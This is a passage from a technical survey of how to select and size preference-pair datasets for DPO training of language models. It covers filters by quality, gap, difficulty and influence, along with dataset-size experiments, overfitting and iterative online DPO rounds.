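Djuhera and colleagues tested the final mixture on eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and it beat the Tülu 3 data on all of them by 1.1 to 2.5 points. They credit the last 3,000 added pairs with raising the Llama score from 55.36 to 56.04. But their breakdown by source shows that the Tülu 3 share rose from 76 to 81 percent in the same step, which implies about 12,000 more pairs, while the number of UltraFeedback pairs fell from about 17,000 to 8,000. Because far more than 3,000 pairs changed, the cause of the gain is unclear.

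Anyone who filters pairs by quality should at least count the pairs for each task before and after. A filter that keeps one kind of prompt more often than others will change the proportions of tasks, even if each decision about a single pair is sensible.

### A minimum gap

Djuhera and colleagues ran the clearest test of a gap filter, using the newer HelpSteer3 dataset. They compared keeping the 40 percent of pairs with the widest reward margins against keeping every pair whose label agreed with the reward model.

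| HelpSteer3 version | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.53 | 58.46 |
| Widest 40% of gaps | 50.45 | 57.79 |
| Label agreement | 52.25 | 58.83 |

The agreement filter helped both students a little, but the gap filter hurt both. The gap filter also left much less data, so its result doesn't show that wide gaps themselves are harmful.

A second comparison on the main datasets adds little evidence. The scores for a gap filter combined with the prompt-quality filter match those of the 170,000-pair mixture on all 14 benchmarks for both students, so the two columns probably describe the same runs.

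*Less Is More*, by Deng and colleagues, is among the projects that select pairs by reward margin. Its results show that pairs with the widest gaps under one reward model can be ambiguous under another, which is a reason to check the selected pairs with a second scorer. Builders also need to check the sign of the gap, because a rule based only on size keeps pairs whose rejected response scores far above the chosen one, and those pairs are probably mislabelled. The evidence on pairing rules pointed to a low minimum gap, and nothing in this section supports a higher one for finished datasets.

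### A minimum quality

Researchers have filtered out poor responses since the early days of DPO. In 2024, Filtered DPO (Morimura et al.) used an external reward model to remove low-quality pairs. UltraMix similarly drops the quarter of pairs whose chosen responses score lowest.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, combined quality with the spread of scores. For each prompt they score all the candidate responses and compute two numbers:

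$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i-\mu)^2$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of response $i$, the mean $\mu$ measures quality and the variance $\sigma^2$ measures spread. With two responses, the variance is a quarter of the squared gap between their scores, so ranking pairs by variance is the same as ranking them by reward margin. The score can come from a reward model, an LLM judge or the response's similarity to a reference answer by GPT-4o.

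The rule first removes the third of prompts with the widest spread. It then splits the rest by mean score and keeps the higher-scoring half, a third of the original data. The table shows AlpacaEval win rates for students trained on UltraFeedback with reference-based scores. SimPO is a DPO variant that doesn't use a reference model.

| Training data | Llama 3 8B, DPO | Mistral 7B, DPO | Llama 3 8B, SimPO |
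|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.95 | 4.30 | 3.95 |
| Random third | 13.47 | 6.82 | 4.90 |
| Wide spread | 8.59 | 6.86 | 4.23 |
| Narrow spread, lower quality | 11.55 | 7.20 | 5.17 |
| Narrow spread, higher quality | 17.73 | 6.65 | 25.24 |
| All pairs | 18.19 | 6.81 | 17.54 |

Training on the selected third beat training on all the data only with SimPO. With DPO, the selected third nearly matched the full dataset for the Llama student and made no difference for Mistral. In a repeat with three random seeds, the Llama student scored 16.8 with the selected third, 13.2 with a random third and 18.0 with all the data. The paper describes this repeat as SimPO, but its numbers match the DPO runs. On the repeat's two other chat benchmarks, the random third did about as well as the selected one.

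Lee and colleagues also varied the share of data used from 3.3 to 50 percent. The high-quality, narrow-spread group scored highest at every size, and its scores kept rising as they added pairs. So the method is better at saving money than at improving the student. They estimate that a human label costs $0.67 and a reference answer half a cent. For 60,000 prompts, getting reference answers for all of them and human labels for the selected third would cost about $13,700, compared with $40,200 for labelling everything.

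Quality seems to matter more than narrow spread. A DPO student trained on a random half of the narrow-spread prompts, chosen without regard to quality, scored 13.73, almost the same as one trained on a random third of the whole dataset. The poor result for widely spread prompts is still compatible with requiring a minimum gap, because the narrow-spread group contains two thirds of all prompts, and many of those have a clear gap. The SimPO training curves show that the model ordered most widely spread pairs correctly from the start, which may explain the poor result, since it had little left to learn from them.

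The same scores can be used to look for wrong labels, but the paper's method has a flaw. It computes the cosine similarity between a prompt's four GPT-4 ratings and its four reference-based scores, and flags the prompt if the similarity is low. One flagged prompt asked who sings "Jim Dandy to the Rescue" in the film *Overboard*. The correct answer, LaVern Baker, had a reference-based score of 1.0 but a GPT-4 rating of 2.75, below the 3.25 for an answer that named Cher. The similarity for that prompt is 0.67. Putting the four ratings in the same order as the reference-based scores would raise it only to 0.74, while making all four reference-based scores equal would raise it above 0.99. The measure therefore depends more on how uneven the scores are than on whether the two rankings agree, so a rank correlation would be a better test.

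### Difficulty for the student

Builders disagree about whether to keep difficult pairs. Several selection methods favour pairs with small margins, on the theory that models learn more from close comparisons. But *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the subtitle "The Hidden Risks of Difficult Examples".

Both positions are reasonable because a pair can be difficult for different reasons. The responses may differ in a subtle but real way, the label may be wrong, or the model being trained may lack the knowledge needed to recognize why one answer is better. DPO can easily teach only the subtle difference.

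In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) warm up the model with one epoch (one pass) of DPO on the data, then use each pair's DPO margin to measure its difficulty. They drop the pairs with the lowest and highest margins. Low-margin pairs carry the most weight and may be mislabelled, while high-margin pairs add almost nothing.

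One experiment tested dropping 0, 10, 20 and 30 percent from each end. As the filter became stricter, Llama 3.1 8B's performance roughly rose and then fell. The cut-off is therefore a setting to tune for each student model.

Judging a prompt's difficulty without the student model is easier but less useful. Djuhera and colleagues found that most prompts in all five datasets were rated medium or hard, and they removed only the very easy ones.

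### Measured influence on held-out pairs

The most direct way to value a pair is to train with and without it and compare the results on a validation set, a group of pairs held out from training. That takes one training run per pair. An *influence function* estimates the same effect from gradients. In the simplified form that Zhang and colleagues use, it is a dot product:

$$\text{influence}(d) \approx \nabla L_{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla \ell_d$$

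The first gradient is of the average validation loss, and the second is of the loss on pair $d$. If the validation gradient is (2, 1), a pair with gradient (1, 1) has an influence of 3, so a small training step on it lowers the validation loss. A pair with gradient (−1, 1) has an influence of −1, so a small step on it raises the validation loss. Both gradients depend on the student's current weights, so a pair's influence differs between students and changes during training.

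The influence measure was tested on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs with two small student models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B. At several points during DPO, the pairs were split into thirds by influence, and training continued on one third at a time.

| Third used for further training | Loss on held-out pairs | Average margin on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest influence | Rises | Falls below zero |
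| Middle influence | Falls steadily | Rises |
| Highest influence | Falls, then rises | Rises |

Training on the pairs with the highest influence led to overfitting, although these pairs should have been the best. The average margin and the average loss can rise together because a few very large margins raise the average margin. Suppose two held-out pairs both have a margin of 1, for an average loss of 0.31. If training moves the margins to 5 and −1, the average margin rises to 2, but the average loss also rises, to 0.66. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a validation set is an imperfect guide to human preferences, and that pairs with medium influence are the safest to keep.

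Exact influence is slow to compute. For Llama-3.2-1B on one H100 GPU, the validation gradient took about 4 hours and the 5,000 pairs another 6. The validation gradient has to be computed only once per checkpoint, so 60,000 pairs would take about 76 hours. Two faster measures replace it, and together they took five minutes on the same pairs. One is the DPO margin after the warm-up. The other is the student's loss on a pair minus the loss of a copy of the student trained on the validation pairs. A positive difference means that training on the validation pairs also helps with that pair.

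The final rule, LossDiff-IRM, keeps pairs in the middle range on both measures. Its selections overlapped with the exact method's by 70 to 78 percent in the two small models. For comparison, two unrelated rules that each kept 64 percent of the data would overlap by 64 percent on average. On Pythia-410M, students trained on LossDiff-IRM's selections scored about the same as those trained on the exact method's.

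The main experiment used UltraFeedback, with a fifth of the pairs as the validation set. The table shows each student's length-corrected win rate against its own SFT model on AlpacaEval prompts.

| Student | Share kept | All pairs | Random | GPT-4 filter | Reward-model filter | LossDiff-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 78.4 | 75.9 | 81.1 | 83.8 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 64% | 63.9 | 64.1 | 63.8 | 69.4 | 71.5 |
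| Pythia 2.8B | 64% | 67.1 | 64.0 | 67.1 | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 52% | 66.2 | 68.2 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 76.4 |
| Pythia 410M | 56% | 73.5 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 80.6 | 85.2 |

LossDiff-IRM gave the best result for every student, 8 to 12 points above training on all the pairs. The pairs it rejected were much worse training data, and the Llama student scored only 61.2 when trained on them alone.

Random subsets moved the score by up to three points in either direction, so smaller differences in the table mean little. The paper reports its main gains as relative percentages, not points, and its 15 percent figure for Qwen is higher than the table implies (about 11 percent). Zhang and colleagues also tuned the cut-offs, which may have helped their method. Their rule wasn't always the best choice, since the Qwen student scored higher on the same test (74.1) with RS-DPO, Khaki and colleagues' minimum-gap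 method.

They also flipped up to 40 percent of the validation labels. The results got worse as more labels were flipped, but in many cases were still better than those from training on all the data.

### Selecting pairs before anyone labels them

*Active selection* chooses which pairs to send to a labeller. It is useful when labels are expensive, but it can't catch wrong labels, because no labels exist yet.

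*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection in online DPO, where the student writes new responses throughout training and a judge labels them. The active method first picked the prompts on which the student was least certain, then the pairs whose two responses differed most in the score implied by the student's own probabilities. The control used the same number of labels on randomly picked pairs. Four students of up to 7 billion parameters trained for helpfulness, harmlessness or instruction following, with judges that ranged from a small reward model to GPT-5.

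Active selection did not consistently improve win rate, and each cycle of selection and training took 20.2 times as long. Under both methods, Qwen3-1.7B won 50 to 60 percent of comparisons with its SFT model, as judged by a strong open reward model.

The active method did help one student, Gemma-2B, when it was trained for harmlessness. With random selection, the model's general ability sometimes collapsed. With the weakest judge, random selection lowered benchmark accuracy by an average of 12.4 points, with a standard deviation of 14.1 across runs, while active selection lowered it by only 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The win rate against the SFT model did not reveal the collapse, since it could rise above 90 percent while benchmark accuracy dropped by more than 10 points.

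Oh and colleagues argue that the student's own samples are already close to what it needs, so a random choice is a strong baseline. Their measure of uncertainty may also be weak. It sums the negative log-probability of every token in a response, so a 400-token answer scores about four times as high as a 100-token answer with the same uncertainty per token. The rule may therefore favor prompts with long answers over prompts with uncertain ones.

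ActiveDPO reports gains from another active selection method. Both results can be true because the outcome depends on the selection rule and the pool. Oh and colleagues tested only one rule and say others might work better. There is also less to gain from selecting among the student's own fresh responses than from filtering a mixed public dataset with many useless pairs.

### Is the value in the pair or in the match?

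A filter based on a reward model selects the same pairs for every student model, which assumes that a pair is equally useful to all of them. Zhang and colleagues argue that the same pair can help one model and harm another. They found that the pairs selected for different Pythia models overlapped more than those selected for models from different families.

Their own results support part of both views. The reward-model filter, which ignores the student, beat training on all pairs for all five students and achieved 43 to 72 percent of LossDiff-IRM's gain, depending on the student. So a large part of a pair's value seems to depend on the data rather than the student, probably because a wrong label or a bad answer harms any student.

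The remaining gain, 2 to 6 points, came from the student-dependent rule, but this part is less certain because the rule also used a validation set and the thresholds were tuned. Low overlap between two students' selections also doesn't prove that training on the other's selection would hurt results, since two different subsets can be equally good. A more direct test is to train one student on the pairs selected for another. If it does as well as with its own pairs, the rule was mostly finding generally good data.

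The effect of the GPT-4 filter appears to depend on the student model. The filter raised the win rate by 2.7 points for Llama and 6.3 for Pythia 410M, but did not help Qwen3 8B or Pythia 2.8B. On a second test set, Vicuna-Bench, it lowered Qwen's win rate from 62.1 to 52.2, although that set is small.

### Which filters need a pilot run

Filtering by label agreement has the best record for the resources it requires. It helped one student on five datasets and two students on HelpSteer3. Filtering by reward-model score helped all five of Zhang and colleagues' students, whose sizes differ by a factor of 20. A builder can apply either filter to a new dataset with little risk if the reward model suits the task and the mix of tasks stays roughly the same.

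The full UltraMix recipe worked on eight student models, but its thresholds suit the five datasets it used. Filtering by prompt quality alone didn't beat a good dataset left unfiltered. Filtering for wide gaps, selecting for narrow spread, and selecting by difficulty or influence all need a pilot run on the student model to be trained, because their results changed with the model, the loss or the cut-off.

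The pilot needs a control trained on a random subset of the same size. Without one, the builder can't separate the effect of the selection from the effect of training on fewer pairs, which helped some of Zhang and colleagues' student models and hurt others. A second control trained on all the pairs shows whether filtering is worthwhile, since the LIONs project found that training on more data worked better than filtering.

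The filters that take the least compute should run first, so that the others have fewer pairs to process. Percentile cut-offs need recomputing after each step, because each filter changes which pairs fall in the lowest quarter. Three filters that each remove a quarter of the remaining pairs leave only about 42 percent of the data.

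## How many pairs are needed

The smallest dataset in the experiments below has 65 pairs and the largest has 340,000. The count alone is a poor guide to how much a student can learn, because two datasets with the same number of pairs can differ widely in how many prompts, responses and labels they contain.

### Four numbers behind one dataset

Suppose a team samples five responses to each of 10,000 prompts and has a judge score every response. Five responses form ten possible pairs, so the dataset could have 10,000 pairs if the team keeps one per prompt, or up to 100,000 if it keeps them all.

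| | Best with worst | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct prompts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Pairs per prompt | 1 | 10 |
| Total pairs | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Scores paid for | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Training steps per pass, in batches of 32 | 313 | 3,125 |

The larger dataset has ten times as many pairs, but the same prompts and scores. A DPO margin is the difference between the model's implicit rewards for two responses, so four suitable margins for a prompt determine the other six. At the start of training, the ten pairs give the same update as four copies of the best-worst pair plus two copies of the pair that prefers the second-best response to the fourth-best. One badly wrong score can also mislabel four pairs, because each response appears in four.

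Published pair counts often don't show this. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes 5,386 expert-annotated pairs, but they come from 2,243 prompts, most of which have one accepted response and two or three rejected ones. *LIONs* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes UltraFeedback as 64,000 prompts and 256,000 responses, enough for a million pairs. Four responses per prompt allow only 384,000 distinct pairs, so the million probably includes the same pair several times, for instance once for each of the four qualities GPT-4 rated.

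The number of labels can also be much larger than the number of pairs. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a method in which a judge scores four responses per prompt, and the best and worst form a pair. The method then drops helpfulness pairs if the top score is 6 or less, the scores differ by less than 2, or one response is more than 1.5 times as long as the other. Each remaining pair therefore requires at least four scores, or eight on average if half the prompts fail these checks.

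### Ten times the data against five filters

Yu and colleagues tested the effect of dataset size on Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model. They drew random subsets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 pairs from a 264,000-pair mixture of six public datasets, and trained on each for different numbers of steps. With a fixed dataset, results soon levelled off or got worse as training continued. With larger datasets, results levelled off later and at a higher score.

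| Training pairs | Chat win rate | Average of six knowledge and reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 8.8 | 54.67 |
| 10,000 | 12.7 | 55.31 |
| 100,000 | 14.9 | 55.96 |

The chat score comes from a version of Arena-Hard in which the opponent is GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first 10,000 pairs added 3.9 points. The next 90,000 added 2.2, which is not much more than the sampling error of about 1.5 points on 500 prompts.

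They also tried five filters, which picked 10,000 pairs by response length, judged quality, prompt diversity, score gap or a combination. A random 100,000 pairs beat all five on both benchmarks, and only their own filter did as well as a random 10,000 on both. These filters kept under 4 percent of the pool, far less than most of the filters in the previous section. This is good evidence that selection doesn't make up for throwing away most of a dataset, but not evidence against removing a quarter of the pairs for bad labels.

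The best beta was about the same for every dataset size, so a builder can save compute by tuning it on 10,000 pairs. A subset of 1,000 was too small to show meaningful differences between settings.

### Results by task since 2025

The *LIONs* curve was still rising at 100,000 pairs. Newer experiments mostly flatten much earlier.

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes training SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 to 340,000 pairs with APO-zero, a variant of DPO. Performance was stable across that range, except that the model's extended-thinking mode got worse beyond 100,000 pairs. The final model used 169,000 pairs, and the team plans to use smaller sets when comparing ideas in future projects. For its reasoning data, the team paired a 32B Qwen model's responses with a 0.6B model's. A model may need few examples to learn a contrast that large and consistent, whereas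 the mixture in *LIONs* combined several judges with different preferences. No one has tested this explanation.

*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) reports that adding pairs barely changed DPO's results. The score was 80.56 with 5,000 pairs, 80.91 with 15,000 and 80.25 with 20,000, and two other measures moved by less than a point. The extra pairs came from sampling more responses to the same prompts, so the effect of adding new prompts remains unknown.

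In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) split up to 20,000 training examples between SFT and DPO on tasks with checkable answers, mainly using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. With fewer than 1,000 examples, using them all for SFT worked best. As the total grew, it helped to use a larger share for DPO, although in maths even the best split was only modestly better than SFT alone.

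In their main comparison, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did as well on summaries, helpfulness and GSM8K as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT. The larger set had 15,000 SFT examples instead of 1,250, but only 5,000 pairs instead of 3,750, so the comparison mostly shows that the extra SFT data added little. Some SFT was still essential. DPO applied directly to the base model with 10,000 pairs did poorly at maths, and replacing a tenth of those pairs with SFT examples largely fixed this.

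Lee and colleagues' reasoning experiment gives another point on the maths curve, since 5,000 selected pairs came within 0.65 points of the full 16,500.

The way pairs are built can matter as much as their number. *AIR* (2025) started with ordinary DPO on the Tülu 3 SFT model, kept the number of pairs at 14,000, and improved the labelling, the response pairs and the choice of prompts step by step. The final version scored 5.3 points higher on average than the ordinary DPO run. *AIR* predicts further gains from larger datasets but doesn't test this.

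### Why the curve flattens

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, give a mathematical reason for diminishing returns. They measure how far a DPO model trained on $n$ labelled pairs falls short of the best possible one, where "best" means the highest average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. When $n$ is large enough, with high probability,

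$$\text{shortfall} \;\le\; \frac{C}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(I\,\Sigma^{\dagger}\right)$$

$C$ is a constant. The matrix $I$ measures how much each direction of change in the parameters affects the model's behaviour, and $\Sigma$ measures how much the labelled pairs reveal about each direction. The dagger denotes a form of matrix inverse, and $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. The error in the parameters shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, and near the optimum the shortfall grows with the square of that error, so the shortfall shrinks as $1/n$. The paper also proves a matching lower bound, so no other way of training on the same pairs improves the rate.

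If the shortfall is 10 points at 1,000 pairs, it is 1 point at 10,000 and 0.1 at 100,000, so the second tenfold increase in pairs gains a tenth as much as the first.

Pairs aren't interchangeable, because the trace depends on how evenly their information is spread. If the student has two equally important things to learn, and 90 percent of the information in the pairs concerns the first, the trace is 1/0.9 + 1/0.1 = 11.1. An even split gives 1/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 4, so the uneven dataset needs 2.8 times as many pairs for the same bound. Ten pairs on one prompt are likely to be uneven in this way.

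The theorem assumes that the model can represent the true preferences and that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. Neither assumption holds for real datasets, so the formula cannot be used to calculate how many pairs a project needs.

### A few hundred pairs

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) tests GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, on continuing Shakespeare's sonnets from their first three lines. In each pair, the chosen response is Shakespeare's own continuation and the rejected one comes from the model. The score measures how many short character sequences the output shares with the original.

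| Pairs | Best score | Gain over SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 97, from sonnets already used in SFT | 41.94 | +0.19 |
| 65, from unseen sonnets | 41.74 | +0.28 |
| 325, from the same 65 unseen sonnets | 41.46 | 0 |

The score of a single SFT model had a standard deviation of 0.28 across random seeds, so neither gain is distinguishable from noise. The third dataset paired each Shakespeare continuation with five different rejected ones. The model scored best before the first pass over this dataset, and training after that made it worse.

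A shortage of pairs may be only part of the explanation. On another task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, DPO on 283,000 pairs raised the same model's accuracy from 89.87 to 90.05 percent. A small model that has already learned what it can from SFT may gain little from DPO, however many pairs are used. The loss printed in the paper also omits the reference model, so these runs may not be standard DPO.

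Small datasets have worked elsewhere. Han and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews with 175 pairs. At the same distance from the reference model, well-chosen pairs led to more positive reviews than arbitrary ones. Tsai and colleagues raised Llama 3.1 8B's win rate from 31.7 to 38.1 with 1,815 pairs, in a margin sweep that also changed the number of pairs. But 230 human-labelled pairs made one of Banerjee and colleagues' student models worse at summaries, and it needed about 6,000 to recover.

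In the successful cases, the model could already produce the preferred behavior. GPT-2-large writes some positive reviews before DPO, and Llama already gives some good answers, so DPO only had to make them more common, whereas writing like Shakespeare is a new skill for GPT-2. Film sentiment also means nearly the same thing on every prompt, so all 175 pairs train the model toward similar behavior. These studies differ in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't establish a minimum number of pairs.

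For broad conversation, the smallest convincing human-labelled dataset covered here is larger, at about 11,000 pairs. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) reports that a 7B model trained on these pairs with DPO beat its SFT version 64 to 36. The model had written all the responses, and the builders picked the two most different answers to each request for people to compare.

### Splitting a fixed budget

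Suppose a builder can pay for 30,000 scores, has plenty of prompts, and takes one best-worst pair from each prompt. The table uses the scorer from the section on gaps, whose noise is half as large as the spread in true quality. The "Worth in clean pairs" column is the number of pairs times $(1-2e)^2$, where $e$ is the share of wrong labels. The last column is the chosen response's true quality, in standard deviations above the student's average.

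| Responses per prompt | Prompts (and pairs) | Wrong labels | Worth in clean pairs | Quality of chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15,000 | 15% | 7,500 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 6% | 7,800 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 6,000 | 1% | 5,700 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 | 1.38 |

With two responses per prompt, half the budget's value is lost to wrong labels. Three responses give slightly more usable signal and a clearly better chosen response, so two is hard to justify with this scorer. Going from three to five reduces the number of prompts by 40 percent but raises the chosen response's quality again, which is worthwhile if Pan and colleagues are right about how much that quality matters. Ten responses leave too few prompts. More responses per prompt would be better with a noisier scorer, and fewer would be better with a verifier that never errs, as long as the samples include both a right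 and a wrong answer.

In experiments, returns diminish after about five responses per prompt. When Huang and Goyal raised the number from five to eight for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, they had to score 60 percent more responses, and the AlpacaEval score rose from 22.4 to 23.4, a gain smaller than the sampling error. They suspect that a single model's responses don't vary enough for larger samples to help. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) cites earlier work in which five samples were enough for significant gains.

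When people compare responses, each comparison takes them the same work whether the two responses came from a pool of two or of twenty. Sampling takes little compute, so it makes sense to generate many responses and label few. *Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts* (2024) picks a small subset, such as two responses, that are good and different from each other, and sends only those to the annotator. Han and colleagues found that their selection rule helped both in choosing which 175 of 1,000 prompts to label and in choosing which two of eight responses to compare on each prompt. They didn't test which use helped more.

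The number of pairs needed matters more when each label costs more. Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0011 for a GPT-4o preference label and cite $0.67 for a human one. At those prices, 100,000 labels cost $110 from GPT-4o and $67,000 from human annotators.

### Overfitting to the same pairs

When new pairs run out, a builder can train longer on the old ones. Yu and colleagues measured how this affects preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs that the model orders correctly. Compute is relative to the second row.

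| Pairs | Compute | Held-out accuracy | Held-out loss | Held-out margin | Chat win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 48.6% | 0.69 | 0.00 | 9.3 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 69.2% | 0.63 | 0.21 | 10.7 |
| 10,000 | 15 | 57.4% | 1.33 | 0.79 | 13.2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 63.3% | 0.64 | 0.40 | 11.1 |
| 100,000 | 26 | 65.5% | 0.65 | 0.54 | 14.8 |

Training on the same 10,000 pairs with fifteen times the compute cut accuracy by 12 points and raised the loss to 1.33, nearly twice the 0.69 of a model that has learned nothing. The average margin also rose, as it did when Zhang and colleagues overtrained on high-influence pairs. The last run used even more compute but went over each pair only about a sixth as often, and its accuracy held up.

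Wrong labels probably cause much of the damage, because mislabelled pairs carry the most weight late in training. Further passes over the data mostly train the student on those pairs, and it can lower their loss only by memorising them.

Chat performance, in the last column, improved from 10.7 to 13.2 during the same run that sharply reduced held-out accuracy. The held-out pairs came from public datasets with a mix of human and AI labels, and a model can score higher with the benchmark's judge while getting worse at predicting those labels. A fall in held-out accuracy is therefore a warning that the student has started to memorise, but it isn't a reliable signal for when to stop training. Yu and colleagues trained their final models for two passes over the data at 2B and one at 8B.

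Reusing the same preferences in new combinations has a similar effect. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) trains a DPO variant on judgements about which of two preferences is stronger. For Llama-3.2-3B, it built between 7,500 and 120,000 of these judgements from 7,500 preferences. Accuracy fell as the number of judgements grew, although the method still beat the DPO baselines.

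To detect overfitting, a builder must split the data by prompt, so that the held-out prompts and responses are new. If the dataset contains all ten pairs from each prompt's five responses and the builder holds out a random tenth of the pairs, nearly every held-out response will also appear in a training pair. The student could then order held-out pairs correctly by memorizing individual responses, and held-out accuracy would stay high while the student overfitted.

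## Making new pairs as the model changes

A builder can have the trained model write new pairs instead of training on the same ones again. This addresses *staleness*, which occurs when pairs that were on-policy at the start of training become off-policy as the model changes.

Suppose a student answers the train question from the first section with the probabilities below. Most of the rejected responses in its dataset will then be the "2 h 35" mistake. Suppose also that DPO cuts that answer's weight to a tenth and leaves the other weights unchanged.

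| Answer | Before DPO | After DPO | Share of mistakes before | Share of mistakes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 h 25 (correct) | 60% | 82% | | |
| 2 h 35 | 30% | 4% | 75% | 23% |
| 3 h 25 | 8% | 11% | 20% | 62% |
| Others | 2% | 3% | 5% | 15% |

The student has improved, but three quarters of the rejected responses still show a mistake it now seldom makes, and only a fifth of the pairs show its most common remaining mistake. New samples from the student would correct those proportions.

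### The loop and its origins

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current student.
2. Score them with a reward model, judge or verifier.
3. Pair them, and drop pairs with unclear labels.
4. Train the student on the new pairs with DPO.
5. Go back to step 1 with the updated student.

Both the chosen and rejected responses need refreshing. Pan and colleagues showed that if the chosen ones stay fixed, training comes close to SFT on them.

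Two 2024 papers shaped this approach. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Shangmin Guo and colleagues had the student write two responses to each prompt in a training batch, and an LLM picked the better one. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Weizhe Yuan and colleagues had the student score its own responses instead. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) applies the same method to step-by-step reasoning. SFT first teaches a model both to reason and to judge, and each later version trains on pairs the previous one wrote and scored.

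### How often to refresh

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes the schedule by $s$, the number of training steps between updates of the model that writes the responses. Training is fully online at $s=1$ and *semi-online* at larger values. According to Tsai and colleagues, that work found semi-online training about as good as fully online and much better than training on a fixed dataset.

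*Humanline* (2025) got its best instruction-following results by sampling once every 32 steps. Sampling at every step was slower, took more compute and gave worse results. Tsai and colleagues instead ran three large rounds. Their first round for a Mistral student had 63,978 pairs, or about 2,000 steps in batches of 32, so by the end of the round the student was training on responses sampled about 2,000 steps earlier.

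### Whether to move the reference model

The reference can remain the original SFT model or be reset to the current student at the start of each round. Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B three times out of four, and the student starts by writing each half the time. At a beta of 1, the optimal student in each round has three times the reference model's odds of writing A rather than B.

| After round | A's share, fixed reference | A's share, updated reference |
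|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 75% | 90% |
| 3 | 75% | 96% |

New rounds with a fixed reference only help the student get closer to the same optimum, but updating the reference each round moves the optimum. If the scores don't change, three full rounds with updates at a beta of 0.1 have the same optimum as one round at 0.033. Updating the reference also sets every margin back to zero, so pairs carried over from earlier rounds regain a weight of 0.5 even if the student has already learned them.

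Tsai and colleagues and *Humanline* updated the reference. Oh and colleagues kept it fixed, as did Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) in *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*. Neither Tsai's group nor Yang's tested the alternative. A fixed reference is more cautious when the scorer is weak, because it limits how far the scorer's errors can shift the student.

### Gains round by round

Tsai and colleagues split the UltraFeedback prompts into three parts and used a new part in each round. They sampled and rated responses as in their margin experiment, with five responses per prompt. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates against GPT-4o's answers.

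| | Llama 3.1 8B, rated by GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B, rated by Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B, rated by GPT-4o | Mistral 7B, rated by Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 31.7 | 31.7 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Round 1 | 39.0 | 37.4 | 9.9 | 16.4 |
| Round 2 | 41.6 | 40.0 | 13.6 | 14.3 |
| Round 3 | 45.3 | 40.1 | 18.4 | 16.3 |

The gains continued through round 3 when GPT-4o was the rater. When the rater was a larger model from the student's own family, they stopped after round 2 for Llama and after round 1 for Mistral. GPT-4o was also the benchmark's judge, so some of the continued gains may come from the student sounding more like GPT-4o. Against the older GPT-4-0613, the Mistral student rated by GPT-4o went from 18.4 to 33.6, 38.7 and then 38.2, so its gains ended after round 2.

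Each configuration ran only once. Because each round also brought new prompts, the experiment can't separate the benefit of fresh responses from the benefit of more prompts. Tsai and colleagues note that they lacked a control trained for the same number of steps on the pairs from round 1.

Each round took 11 to 14 hours on four A100 GPUs, with three to four hours for generation, about two for rating and six to eight for training. The three rounds used about 126,000 GPT-4o calls, roughly half to write its own responses and half to rate the candidates. The Llama student gained 7.3 points in the first round and 6.3 in the next two combined, so each later round added, on average, less than half as much for similar compute.

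In a separate set of runs, leaving out those GPT-4o responses lowered the Llama student's score from 43.9 to 37.0, still 5.3 points above the starting model. Including them but always marking them as chosen gave 35.2. By round 3 the rater scored the student's responses higher than GPT-4o's on average, so that rule would have mislabelled many pairs.

### Keeping or dropping old pairs

Tsai and colleagues also replayed old pairs, up to 30 percent of those from the previous round and 15 percent of those from the round before that. After three rounds, the run without old pairs scored 35.0, while the matching run with them scored 44.9. They suggest that a student model goes back to its earlier mistakes when it no longer sees them in training, but they didn't check its answers for this.

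Yang and colleagues got the opposite result. They trained their student model first on the UltraFeedback pairs, then on new pairs for selected prompts. Adding back all the remaining UltraFeedback pairs at full weight lowered the model's length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 50.4 to 38.4.

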